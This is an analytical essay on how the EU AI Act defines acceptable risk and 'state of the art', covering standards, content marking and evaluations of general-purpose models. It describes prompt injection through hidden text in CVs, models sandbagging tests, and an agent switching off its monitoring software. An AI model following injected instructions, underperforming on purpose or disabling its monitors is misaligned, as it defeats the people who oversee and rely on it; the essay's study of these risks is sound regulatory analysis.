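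Reasonableness also doesn't settle who does the weighing. The provider does it first, and as Fraser and Bello y Villarino admit, it has a commercial interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. There is also no common unit for comparing money with discrimination. Official guidance could help, but the draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on the obligations themselves was to follow.

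In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads proportionality and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") into the final text of the Act. Teichmann defines the state of the art as the knowledge and technology reasonably available to practitioners. On this reading, a provider should use established methods unless it has a compelling reason not to, and should keep reducing risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The level of acceptable risk then falls as techniques improve. For example, some bias in a system may be tolerable while no method can remove it, but not once such a method exists.

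Article 9 could be interpreted as requiring providers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), although the legislators did not write that rule into it. This interpretation gives providers a stopping point that does not depend only on what other firms do. It has some basis in the text, since recital 64 calls for measures that are "proportionate and effective", and many of the requirements use the word "appropriate". But Article 9(5) uses the phrase "technically feasible", not "reasonably practicable", and a measure can be feasible without being worth its cost.

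Teichmann also gives two different answers in the hardest case. Early in the article, Teichmann says that a system should not be deployed if its risk stays unacceptable despite state-of-the-art measures, which matches the yardstick reading. Later, Teichmann discusses an AI system that balances the load on an electricity grid and has a rare fault that could cause a blackout. If nobody knows how to remove the fault, the provider might argue that the risk is as low as current technology allows, and is therefore acceptable until someone finds a solution. This second answer comes close to the ceiling reading.

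Reconciling them would require an upper limit on risk that applies even when no further reduction is practicable. ALARP normally has such a limit, but Teichmann equates the intolerable zone with the practices that Article 5 bans. That does not help in judging an individual hiring tool or grid controller, because the Act permits their use. Teichmann also notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias.

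### A hiring tool that applicants can manipulate

All the numbers in this example are invented. A firm sells a hiring tool built on a language model. An employer uses it to rank 100,000 applications a year and interviews the top 5,000 applicants. In 1,000 of the applications, the applicant has hidden a sentence in white text on a white background, telling the model to rate the candidate as outstanding. A human reader wouldn't see the sentence, but the model processes it with the rest of the text and may follow it. Each time this works, a better-qualified applicant loses an interview.

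Article 15(5) covers this kind of attack by requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the defences must also deal with inputs designed to make the model err. An applicant who tries to instruct the tool through a CV is unauthorised in this sense, because being allowed to submit a CV doesn't include authority to instruct the tool.

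Two defences exist. Most providers already use one of them, and the other is experimental.

| Invented figures, per year | Accepted defence | Experimental defence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts stopped | 90% | 98% |
| Manipulated applications that succeed | 100 | 20 |
| Share of interviews lost to manipulation | 2% | 0.4% |
| Honest applications wrongly flagged | 99 | 495 |
| Additional cost | None | €60,000 |
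| Evidence | Use by many firms | One laboratory study |

If accepted practice is a floor, a provider without the accepted defence falls short unless it can show that it has an equally good alternative. If accepted practice is a ceiling, a provider with that defence has done enough. On the yardstick reading, a provider with the defence must still consider whether losing 100 interviews a year to manipulation is acceptable. Invisible text would not fool a recruiter reading applications unaided, so the tool handles this hazard worse than the process it replaces, though recruiters make other mistakes.

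The experimental defence would save another 80 interviews for €60,000, or €750 each. That does not look grossly disproportionate to the loss of a chance at a job, so on cost alone ALARP might require it. But the defence would also wrongly flag 396 more honest applicants, and the evidence that it stops 98% of attempts comes from a single study. If applicants adapted and it stopped only 85% in real use, 150 attempts would succeed, more than with the accepted defence. A provider who recorded these reasons could justify waiting to adopt it.

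The provider could also reduce the risk by ordinary means. Suppose it designs the tool so that a recruiter reads each of the 5,000 selected applications before the employer sends invitations. The tool hides its score at this stage because people tend to defer to a machine's rating, a tendency that Article 14 requires providers to address. If the recruiters catch 80 of the 100 manipulated applications, 20 remain, the same number as with the experimental defence. At three minutes per application and €40 an hour, the check costs €10,000. An authority can therefore insist on a lower residual risk without making the provider use an immature technique.

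The readings differ more if the accepted defence is poor. Suppose it stops only 40% of attempts, and nobody has anything better. Then 600 manipulated applications succeed and take 12% of the interviews. A provider would still comply if accepted practice were a ceiling, but on the yardstick reading it almost certainly would not, unless it added something like the recruiters' check. That would leave 120 successful manipulations, or 2.4% of the interviews. If no combination of measures reduced the risk enough, the provider would have to restrict the tool to a less sensitive task or keep it off the market.

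Whether 2.4% is low enough depends on the threshold the provider set before testing. The system would pass with a threshold of 3% and fail with one of 2%. The Act contains no figure that an authority could use to show that either threshold was wrong.

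## Who writes down the state of the art when techniques are new?

A provider who wants a figure for acceptable risk will probably turn to a harmonised standard. The private committee of experts that writes these standards will in practice decide what counts as the state of the art for most providers, because following the standards gives a presumption of conformity.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

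CEN and Cenelec set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, almost two years before the European Commission first asked them for standards. The Commission described the rest of the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions.

The committee's experts draft the text in working groups. Seven Commission officials observe, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees compliance with the Act. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the standards. The Commission regards the technical content as the standards bodies' responsibility and says it may not interfere with it as long as the standard fits the law. Small differences in wording matter because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. An annex matches the standard to the articles of the Act.

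The committee then sends its draft to the national standards bodies for comment, a stage called the enquiry. They normally vote on a revised text afterwards. In October 2025, CEN and Cenelec decided to speed up the AI standards by skipping this vote whenever the enquiry result was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. The two bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary, but they may now publish a standard with flaws that reviewers have already pointed out.

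The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request for the standard. For AI, it relies on staff of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service, rather than outside consultants. About a dozen officials practised this in February 2025 by reviewing all existing drafts. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

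A citation does not lapse when techniques advance. The European Parliament or a member state can object that a cited standard falls short of the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An outdated standard could therefore keep protecting the providers who follow it until the committee replaces it or somebody objects.

### If the standards are late or poor

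The Commission can also write technical rules itself. Article 41 allows it to adopt "common specifications" if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline, depart from the request or fail to address fundamental rights adequately. It may do this only if it has not cited a suitable standard and does not expect to within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

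The Commission's power to step in is least useful for new techniques. Under a recital in the EU AI Act (2024), the Commission should first consider whether a standard is late because its subject is technically complex. If nobody yet knows how to write a good standard, the Commission would presumably struggle too.

When legislators postponed the high-risk requirements in 2026, they chose fixed dates, although the Commission had proposed making the dates depend on when the standards were ready. As the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, the requirements will therefore apply whether or not the standards are ready.

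### Where the standards stand

The table combines information from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, and from the published drafts. It also includes later entries from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Adopted 12 July 2026; cited in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October 2026 |
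| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development, July 2026 |
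| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the quality management standard as the first supporting the Act. The standard covers how a provider in any sector organises its work, so a firm can follow it completely and still not know which defence against manipulated inputs is good enough.

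EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the Commission could cite the risk management standard around the middle of 2027, a few months before the requirements for hiring tools and other Annex III systems apply. The standards that had not reached enquiry by July 2026 have less time to absorb delays.

### Thresholds or procedures?

Technical rules can be exact enough for a manufacturer to tell whether its product meets them. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, cite the Commission's common specifications for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes Covid-19. These set out how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, what to record and which thresholds the test must exceed.

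The draft risk management standard is far less exact. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, both for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must also identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, apply controls in a set order of priority, and keep reviewing the results after the system is on sale. One annex discusses criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is "informative", so it contains no requirements.

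Under the draft, the firm behind the hiring tool in the earlier example would have to use a documented process to set its threshold for interviews lost to manipulation, and support that threshold with evidence. An assessor could reject a figure that the firm had plainly invented to suit its results. But if the firm had good arguments for 3% and a competitor had good arguments for 2%, the assessor would find no number in the draft to decide between them.

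The draft also treats "state of the art" and "generally acknowledged state of the art" as synonyms and defines them almost exactly as the Commission's request does. The engineers on the committee therefore take "state of the art" to mean accepted good practice, even without the qualifier "generally acknowledged". This is some evidence of ordinary technical usage, but it does not bind a court interpreting Article 55, which omits the qualifier.

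Robustness is harder to judge, because none of the main projects on the Luxembourg list has the word in its title. The committee has evidently rearranged its plans, since the risk management draft refers to a single standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, while the list has a separate part for each. A published international series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. A provider can use an assessment method to measure robustness, but also needs to know what result is sufficient. The legislators seem to have expected this gap, since Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness.

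Pouget and Zuhdi offer a technical explanation for the lack of thresholds. Engineers can check ordinary software component by component and then as a whole, but they cannot do this with most machine-learning systems. They have to rely on tests instead, and a system that does well in tests may still fail in a new situation. AI also covers many techniques, and a measure that suits one may be useless for another. Standards bodies therefore tend to write about processes and documentation, which they can agree on.

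### Marking AI-generated content

The Commission has already had to spell out the "generally acknowledged state of the art" for content marking, where techniques are immature. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect its origin. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible given the cost and the type of content. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing.

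Recital 133 lists several techniques. Each has a known weakness.

| Technique | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The file carries a note about its origin | A screenshot or a conversion to another format loses the note |
| Cryptographic provenance | A digital signature shows who made the file and whether anyone has changed it | Anyone who removes the signature leaves an ordinary-looking file |
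| Watermark | The generator hides a pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words | Editing, compression or paraphrasing can weaken or destroy it |
| Fingerprint or log | The provider keeps a record of outputs and compares suspect content with it | It only works if the provider kept the record and lets others check it |

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before Article 50 began to apply. It published guidelines on 20 July. According to Paul, Weiss's summary of the guidelines, no single technique is likely to satisfy all the criteria, so providers will need to combine several, such as a visible label and machine-readable metadata. The visible label is for people and cannot replace the machine-readable mark that Article 50(2) requires.

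Combining metadata with a watermark helps because they fail in different circumstances. Suppose, with invented figures, that reposting removes the metadata from 60% of images and destroys the watermark in 20%. If the two failures are independent, only 12% of images lose both. This calculation applies only to accidental loss, because a person who wants to pass off a fake as genuine will attack both.

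The words "as far as this is technically feasible" also affect how an authority should treat a removable watermark. If no known watermark survives every attack, a provider does not break the law merely because somebody removed one. But a weak watermark alone is not enough if adding signed metadata or a log is feasible and affordable. Providers have fewer options for plain text, since copying a paragraph into an email strips any metadata.

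No single accepted technique is therefore enough to meet the guidelines. A provider would have a weak case for arguing that the individual techniques are generally acknowledged but their combination is not, because practitioners have long known that the techniques complement each other, and Article 50(2) applies its four criteria to the marking solution as a whole. Still, following the code or the guidelines does not create a presumption of conformity, and a court could disagree with the Commission's reading.

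### Objections to the way Europe writes standards

Critics of standardisation say that it is too slow for AI. More than three years passed between the Commission's first request in May 2023 and its first citation of a standard, and that standard is about management. Some delay is unavoidable when a standard is limited to accepted good practice, because practitioners need time to find out what works. Procedures also age more slowly than techniques. A rule that providers must test against current attacks remains useful when the attacks change, unlike a list of attacks from 2025. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

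The lag is most harmful when an old method gives false reassurance. If a standard named a particular test and developers learned to build systems that pass it, the provider would keep its presumption of conformity even as authorities learned less and less from the results. This is a good reason to keep named techniques out of the main text, but leaving them out makes the text vague, as in the risk management draft.

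Industry influence is a separate complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and make the committee's minutes public. The European Commission (2025) had already conceded to the group that industry supplies most of the participants. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and pointed to EU funding for experts from civil society, universities and small firms.

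The people who build AI systems know most about what works in them. They also know which requirements would be expensive for their employers, and outsiders can't easily tell which knowledge shaped a given clause. The Commission said in January 2025 that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, but had no official figures on its composition. When Corporate Europe Observatory later asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

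In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the European consumer organisation ANEC reports that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Consumer groups can therefore take part in the committee's work, though taking part does not guarantee equal influence. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 and, on 27 November 2026, asked the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

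Access to the finished standards is also limited. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, but the Official Journal publishes only their references, and the standards bodies hold the copyright. In March 2024 the Court ruled for two non-profits that had asked the Commission for copies of such standards. According to Euronews (2024), it found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure.

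The objection about values is harder to answer. An engineer can measure how often a hiring tool ranks equally qualified women below men, but an expert in neural networks has no special authority to decide how large a difference is tolerable, because that is a question about equality. Pouget and Zuhdi found that the people writing the standards largely agree, and were reluctant to set thresholds for fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and the authority. ANEC and the digital rights network EDRi want such decisions to stay within the democratic process.

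Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that standards must nevertheless deal with fundamental rights. Many of the dangers of high-risk AI are violations of those rights, so a standard that ignored rights would fail to address much of what it is meant to reduce. Ho-Dac, a law professor and volunteer member of the French standards commission on AI, also expects such standards to teach developers about rights they might otherwise overlook. This is a persuasive argument for including rights in the risk analysis, but it does not give the committee a mandate to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

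If the committee leaves acceptable risk levels open, the provider sets them, with less public scrutiny than the committee would have had. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission set thresholds with the help of civil society. For example, a consistent 20% disparity in job evaluation scores between protected groups might trigger an investigation, while the threshold for access to medical care might be much lower. People could dispute these numbers, but they would know whom to hold responsible for them.

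### Could the marking approach work for alignment?

The Commission could treat alignment as it treated marking, by accepting that no single method is sufficient and asking developers to combine several. Developers can already train a model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict what it can do without human approval, and have a second model monitor its actions.

The comparison is weaker for measuring success. To test a watermark, a developer can compress and crop 10,000 marked images and count how many a detector still recognises. Other laboratories can repeat the test and will largely agree on what the result means. A developer can also count how often a model misbehaves in 10,000 test conversations. But alignment is meant to produce good behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, including those in which the model could gain from deceiving its users. A low count may mean that the model's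 aims match its developer's intentions, or only that it has learned to behave well in situations that look like tests.

Combining methods is also less reassuring for catching dangerous actions than for marking content. Metadata and watermarks fail for largely separate reasons, whereas a model and its monitor may share training data and therefore miss the same things. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions, together they might miss 1%, or nearly the same 10%. Developers can estimate the overlap for failures they already know how to provoke, but they have little evidence about unknown ones. An unmarked image is usually a small harm, so an authority can tolerate a steady rate of failure and tighten the rules later. That approach would be reckless for a failure that could put a powerful model beyond human control.

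An alignment code modelled on the marking rules could still require developers to use several safeguards, record the known weaknesses of each, and have people try to defeat them. But its drafters would have trouble stating a pass mark. The current standardisation request would not help them, because it covers only high-risk systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission has relied on the 2025 Code of Practice, which the models' developers helped to draft.

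## What counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation of a general-purpose model?

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Eduverse, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke the model into dangerous behaviour. The wording implies that standardised protocols already exist.

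### Do standardised protocols exist?

No harmonised standard covers the evaluation of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standardisation confirms that the standards in development are for high-risk systems. Bertuzzi reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (2025) that the Commission had chosen to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

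Several organisations have published guidance on evaluations. The American standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft about benchmark tests until 31 March 2026. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Another standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* as a useful indication of sufficient access, but not a full account of when each kind of access is necessary.

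The guidance with the best official credentials in Europe is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the EU. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure, choose existing tests that measure it, and check whether the questions could have leaked into the model's training data. It also recommends that they look for the settings in which the model performs best, and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample.

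But this guidance leaves out adversarial testing, the only kind of test that Article 55(1)(a) mentions by name. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, of propensities (what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), and of how much a model helps a person with a task, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. A provider could use it to run a sound test of a model's chemistry knowledge, but would get little help from it in finding out whether the model would resist being shut down.

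A provider would have difficulty arguing that Article 55(1)(a) requires nothing until a formal standard exists, because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears. That option would be pointless if the duty began only with the standard. A more workable reading is that a protocol is "standardised" if it is written down in enough detail for another team to repeat it. The Code comes close to this reading, because it requires reproducible evaluations and treats the use of public tools and technical standards as one of several ways to show reproducibility.

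Evaluations can be only partly standardised, because Measure 3.2 of the Code also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour. They cannot script all of this testing in advance.

### The three levels in the Code

The European Commission hosts a copy of the Code on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, an EU-level governance body, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

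The glossary of that chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, distinguishes three levels of method. The word "appropriate" covers all three.

| Term | Meaning in the Code | Whose view counts |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | What providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks | The providers' |
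| State of the art | Research, governance and technology at the "forefront", a level above best practice | Not specified |
| More innovative | Methods that "go beyond the state of the art" | Not specified |
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for the purpose, at any of the three levels | Not specified |

The Commission's instructions for the high-risk standards define the state of the art as, roughly, what the field accepts as good practice. The Code places accepted practice a level below the state of the art. A model therefore has to meet a higher bar than a high-risk system built on it. If a company trains a model and also sells a hiring tool based on it, widely accepted tests could meet the state of the art for the tool but fall short of it for the model.

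The forefront of research sounds like the strictest level in the Kalkar decision, the state of science and technology, under which a finding counts even if nobody can put it into practice. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) rejects this reading and argues that a measure must be technically feasible for providers to adopt before it can be the state of the art. This requirement brings the Code's definition closer to the middle level, *Stand der Technik*, which also does not depend on general acceptance.

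Any definition in the Act would override the Code's glossary, but the Act doesn't define "state of the art". The Code's definition doesn't bind courts or providers who haven't signed the Code. A non-signatory could therefore argue that Article 55 requires only accepted practice. Article 55 omits the words "generally acknowledged", which weakens that argument, but its use of "standardised" gives the argument some support, since a method rarely becomes standard before many people accept it.

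The Code's drafting history explains why these definitions matter so much. In March 2025, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final chapter. The chairs had left out key performance indicators, which could have given signatories measurable targets, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. They announced that the final version would not have indicators either. The final chapter also omits the third draft's appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the Code. The Code's requirements now adapt to new research mainly through open terms such as "state of the art".

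### Where signatories must reach the state of the art

Most of the duties to work at the forefront concern the assessment of risk.

| Provision | What must be at least state-of-the-art |
|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | The safety framework, in which a company describes how it manages systemic risk |
| Measure 3.2 | Model evaluations |
| Measure 3.3 | Risk modelling, which traces the ways a model could lead to harm |
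| Measure 3.4 | Estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is |
| Appendix 2.2 | Quick benchmarks for showing that a model is no more dangerous than an earlier one |
| Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do or tends to do |
| Appendix 3.3 | Tests of whether safeguards work |

The safeguards themselves need only be "appropriate".

Under Measure 3.4, a signatory must estimate risk with at least state-of-the-art methods, but may express the estimate as a single word such as "moderate". Although a careful analysis can end in a verbal rating, the AI Office can't tell from the rating alone whether the company did the analysis or guessed.

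Under Measure 10.1, signatories must record why they relied on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, and give those reasons to the AI Office on request. They must also have a detailed description of their evaluations ready. A signatory that chose an older test because it was cheaper would have to be able to justify that choice, but would not have to publish the justification.

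### When a simpler test is enough

In recital (a) of the chapter, signatories recognise that they will often have to work at or beyond the forefront, but the recital exempts less advanced methods that can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. Measure 3.2 does not repeat this exemption, so a signatory has to rely on the recital to interpret the measure. The main text does relax the requirements in two other cases. The lighter checks that signatories run between full assessments do not have to follow Appendix 3, and a model that is demonstrably no riskier than an earlier, properly assessed one does not need external evaluators.

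The exemption makes sense where failure in an easy test is informative. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest, shows the model specific sections of code that contain deliberately inserted flaws. Real attackers get no such hints, so success is only a weak sign of danger, but a model that fails even with the hints is unlikely to succeed without them. BountyBench resembles the work of security experts more closely and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and the other two only if the results or other signs pointed to a higher risk.

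Several of these researchers work at the AI Office, although they wrote in a personal capacity. They reason from proportionality, a principle of EU law that binds the AI Office. An evaluation the Office requires must be suitable, which they take to mean realistic, sensitive to changes in the model, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. It must also be necessary, meaning that no equally informative test is less burdensome. Finally, its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

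The exemption is much harder to use when the model may be deceptive. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately underperforming on it, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model might do this, a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. Loss of control may stem from deception, so a simple test will rarely rule out that risk conclusively unless the provider has other evidence, for example that the model is too weak to act on its own for more than a few minutes.

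### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 sets out the requirements for evaluations in a full risk assessment. Signatories conduct this assessment at least before they place a model on the market.

An evaluation needs internal validity, meaning that its result is accurate for the setting in which the evaluators ran it. The glossary mentions large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, keeping test questions out of the training data and close reading of the model's outputs. Detecting rare failures takes a large sample. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 100 clean runs, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, they need roughly 3,000 clean runs.

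External validity is how well a result predicts the model's behaviour outside the test. Running the same artificial scenario 3,000 times does not improve it. Signatories can show external validity by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from real use.

Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A signatory can show this through independent replication or peer review, but it may instead release its materials securely to the AI Office, so the Code does not require publication.

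Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation. Signatories must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, where a model seems weak only because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or too little time, and the risk of deception during the test. The appendix suggests adjusting the model's tools, prompts, scaffolding (the software that lets it carry out a task in many steps) and the computing power it can use while answering, and training it further for the purpose. At a minimum, evaluators must match both the skills of the people who might misuse the model and the way customers are likely to use it. For example, a provider that plans to sell its model as an agent with access to a company's email cannot test it only as a chatbot.

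Under Appendix 3.3, signatories also test their safeguards, including against attempts to get around them. The more a company relies on a filter to declare a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that filter.

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. An indication of this could be a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of directly relevant work. Teams also need enough computing power, staff, information and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. In 2025, however, the research organisation Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

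Access to the model has to be "adequate". Charnock and colleagues tried to make this more precise by assigning a kind of access to each level in the glossary:

- Evaluators with black-box access can only put questions to the model and read its answers. The researchers equate this, together with minimal information about the model, with best practice.
- With grey-box access they also see some of the internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different words. Combined with substantial information, this is the proposed state of the art.
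- White-box access lets them examine the model's internal activity in full and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues class this as more innovative.

Charnock and colleagues add that the levels may change over time. Their top level is less unusual than its label suggests, because Appendix 3.4 already lists activations and gradients, two kinds of internal data that belong to white-box access, among the things evaluators should get "as appropriate". If the AI Office wanted deeper access for a particularly risky model, it could rely on the appendix directly, without having to show that such access was the state of the art.

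Finally, Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators in addition to the signatory's own team. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. The first of two exceptions covers the models already mentioned that are no riskier than a properly assessed predecessor. The second applies if the signatory searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

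### Three ways to test for loss of control

Suppose a provider wants to know whether its new model, working as an agent on the company's computers, would switch off the software that monitors it. This falls under loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess. Researchers have trained models to have this tendency and compared detection methods by counting how many of these models they could detect with each one. The Code lists such deliberately flawed models, known as model organisms, among its examples of evaluation methods.

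| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | All the provider's rivals | The university group that invented it | The provider alone |
| Evidence | Long shared experience | A paper four months old; two other teams have reproduced the results | One internal trial |
| Flawed models caught | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Level in the glossary | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative, if it really is better than B |

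Providers accept Method A among themselves, but Measure 3.2 requires more than that. The provider could use A alone only if a clean result conclusively ruled out the risk. If 100 of 1,000 new models have the tendency and Method A misses 40% of them, 40 flawed models pass along with the 900 sound ones (assuming no false alarms). A model that passes still has a 4.3% chance of being flawed. With Method B, ten flawed models pass, and the chance falls to 1.1%. Neither result is conclusive, but A's is weaker, and the provider knows a better method exists.

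Method B fits the glossary's definition even though no provider uses it, because the definition does not depend on providers' acceptance. The method comes from a single recent paper, but two teams have reproduced its findings. Eder and colleagues count a claim as sufficiently robust if, for instance, peer review or independent reproduction supports it. Without such checks, the provider could fairly object that one recent paper is not yet the forefront.

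Method C succeeded in all ten trials, but its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level, well below the 90% that Method B achieved. The provider also built both the test and the flawed models, and may have unintentionally made the models easy to catch. To be "more innovative" in the Code's sense, a method must go beyond the state of the art, so being new is not enough. Under Recital (f), alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently are welcome, but only if the provider can demonstrate this.

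The safe course is to run B and add C. The provider can then see where their results differ and gather evidence for using C alone next time. Whatever it chooses, Measure 10.1 requires it to record its reasons.

If B had appeared only after the model was on sale, the provider might have had to reopen its assessment. Under Measure 7.6, signatories update their Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. One example of such grounds is a material improvement in evaluation methods. The update is due within "a reasonable amount of time", and the Code sets no fixed deadline for adopting the new method.

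If all the rivals switch to B and nobody invents anything better, B becomes best practice. The state of the art "goes beyond best practice", which, read literally, would mean that there is no state of the art. It would be absurd to find every provider in breach for using the best test in existence. Eder and colleagues propose a reading that avoids this problem, in which a method is best practice if providers validate it and state of the art if the wider community of experts does. B could then be both.

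### Too vague or too demanding?

Eder and colleagues also made the most detailed criticism of the Code's definition, pointing out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine which measures qualify, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. Their criticism carries extra weight because Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the memo, was a vice-chair of the working group on risk assessment when the Code was written. Christoph Winter, general editor of a legal commentary on the Act, similarly observed in a post by the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

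Specialists have found it hard to say what would qualify. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) for developers, basing it mainly on the Safety and Security chapter. The document is a draft with some placeholder sections, and METR stated in it that it did not believe the example was state-of-the-art.

The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) proposes three criteria for a state-of-the-art measure: it must be available, it must be proportionate, and outsiders must be able to verify the claims made for it. The AI Office would assess new methods against these criteria, with help from the Act's panel of independent scientists where necessary, and keep a register of those that qualify. A provider could object that the glossary mentions no community of experts, and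 that no one can comply with the opinion of an undefined group. But the glossary does refer to research, and providers are not the only people who do research on AI safety. A register would deal with the objection better than any argument about wording, because providers could look up what the Office expected of them.

The drafters defend the open wording in the chapter's recitals, where they describe finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and ask readers to interpret the commitments by their purpose because AI develops so quickly. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) also quotes experts involved in the drafting who said that nobody had turned legal rules into such detailed guidelines for general-purpose AI before. A fixed list of tests from July 2025 would have become outdated. This justifies leaving the methods open, but it does not explain why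 the Code names no one to decide between competing claims.

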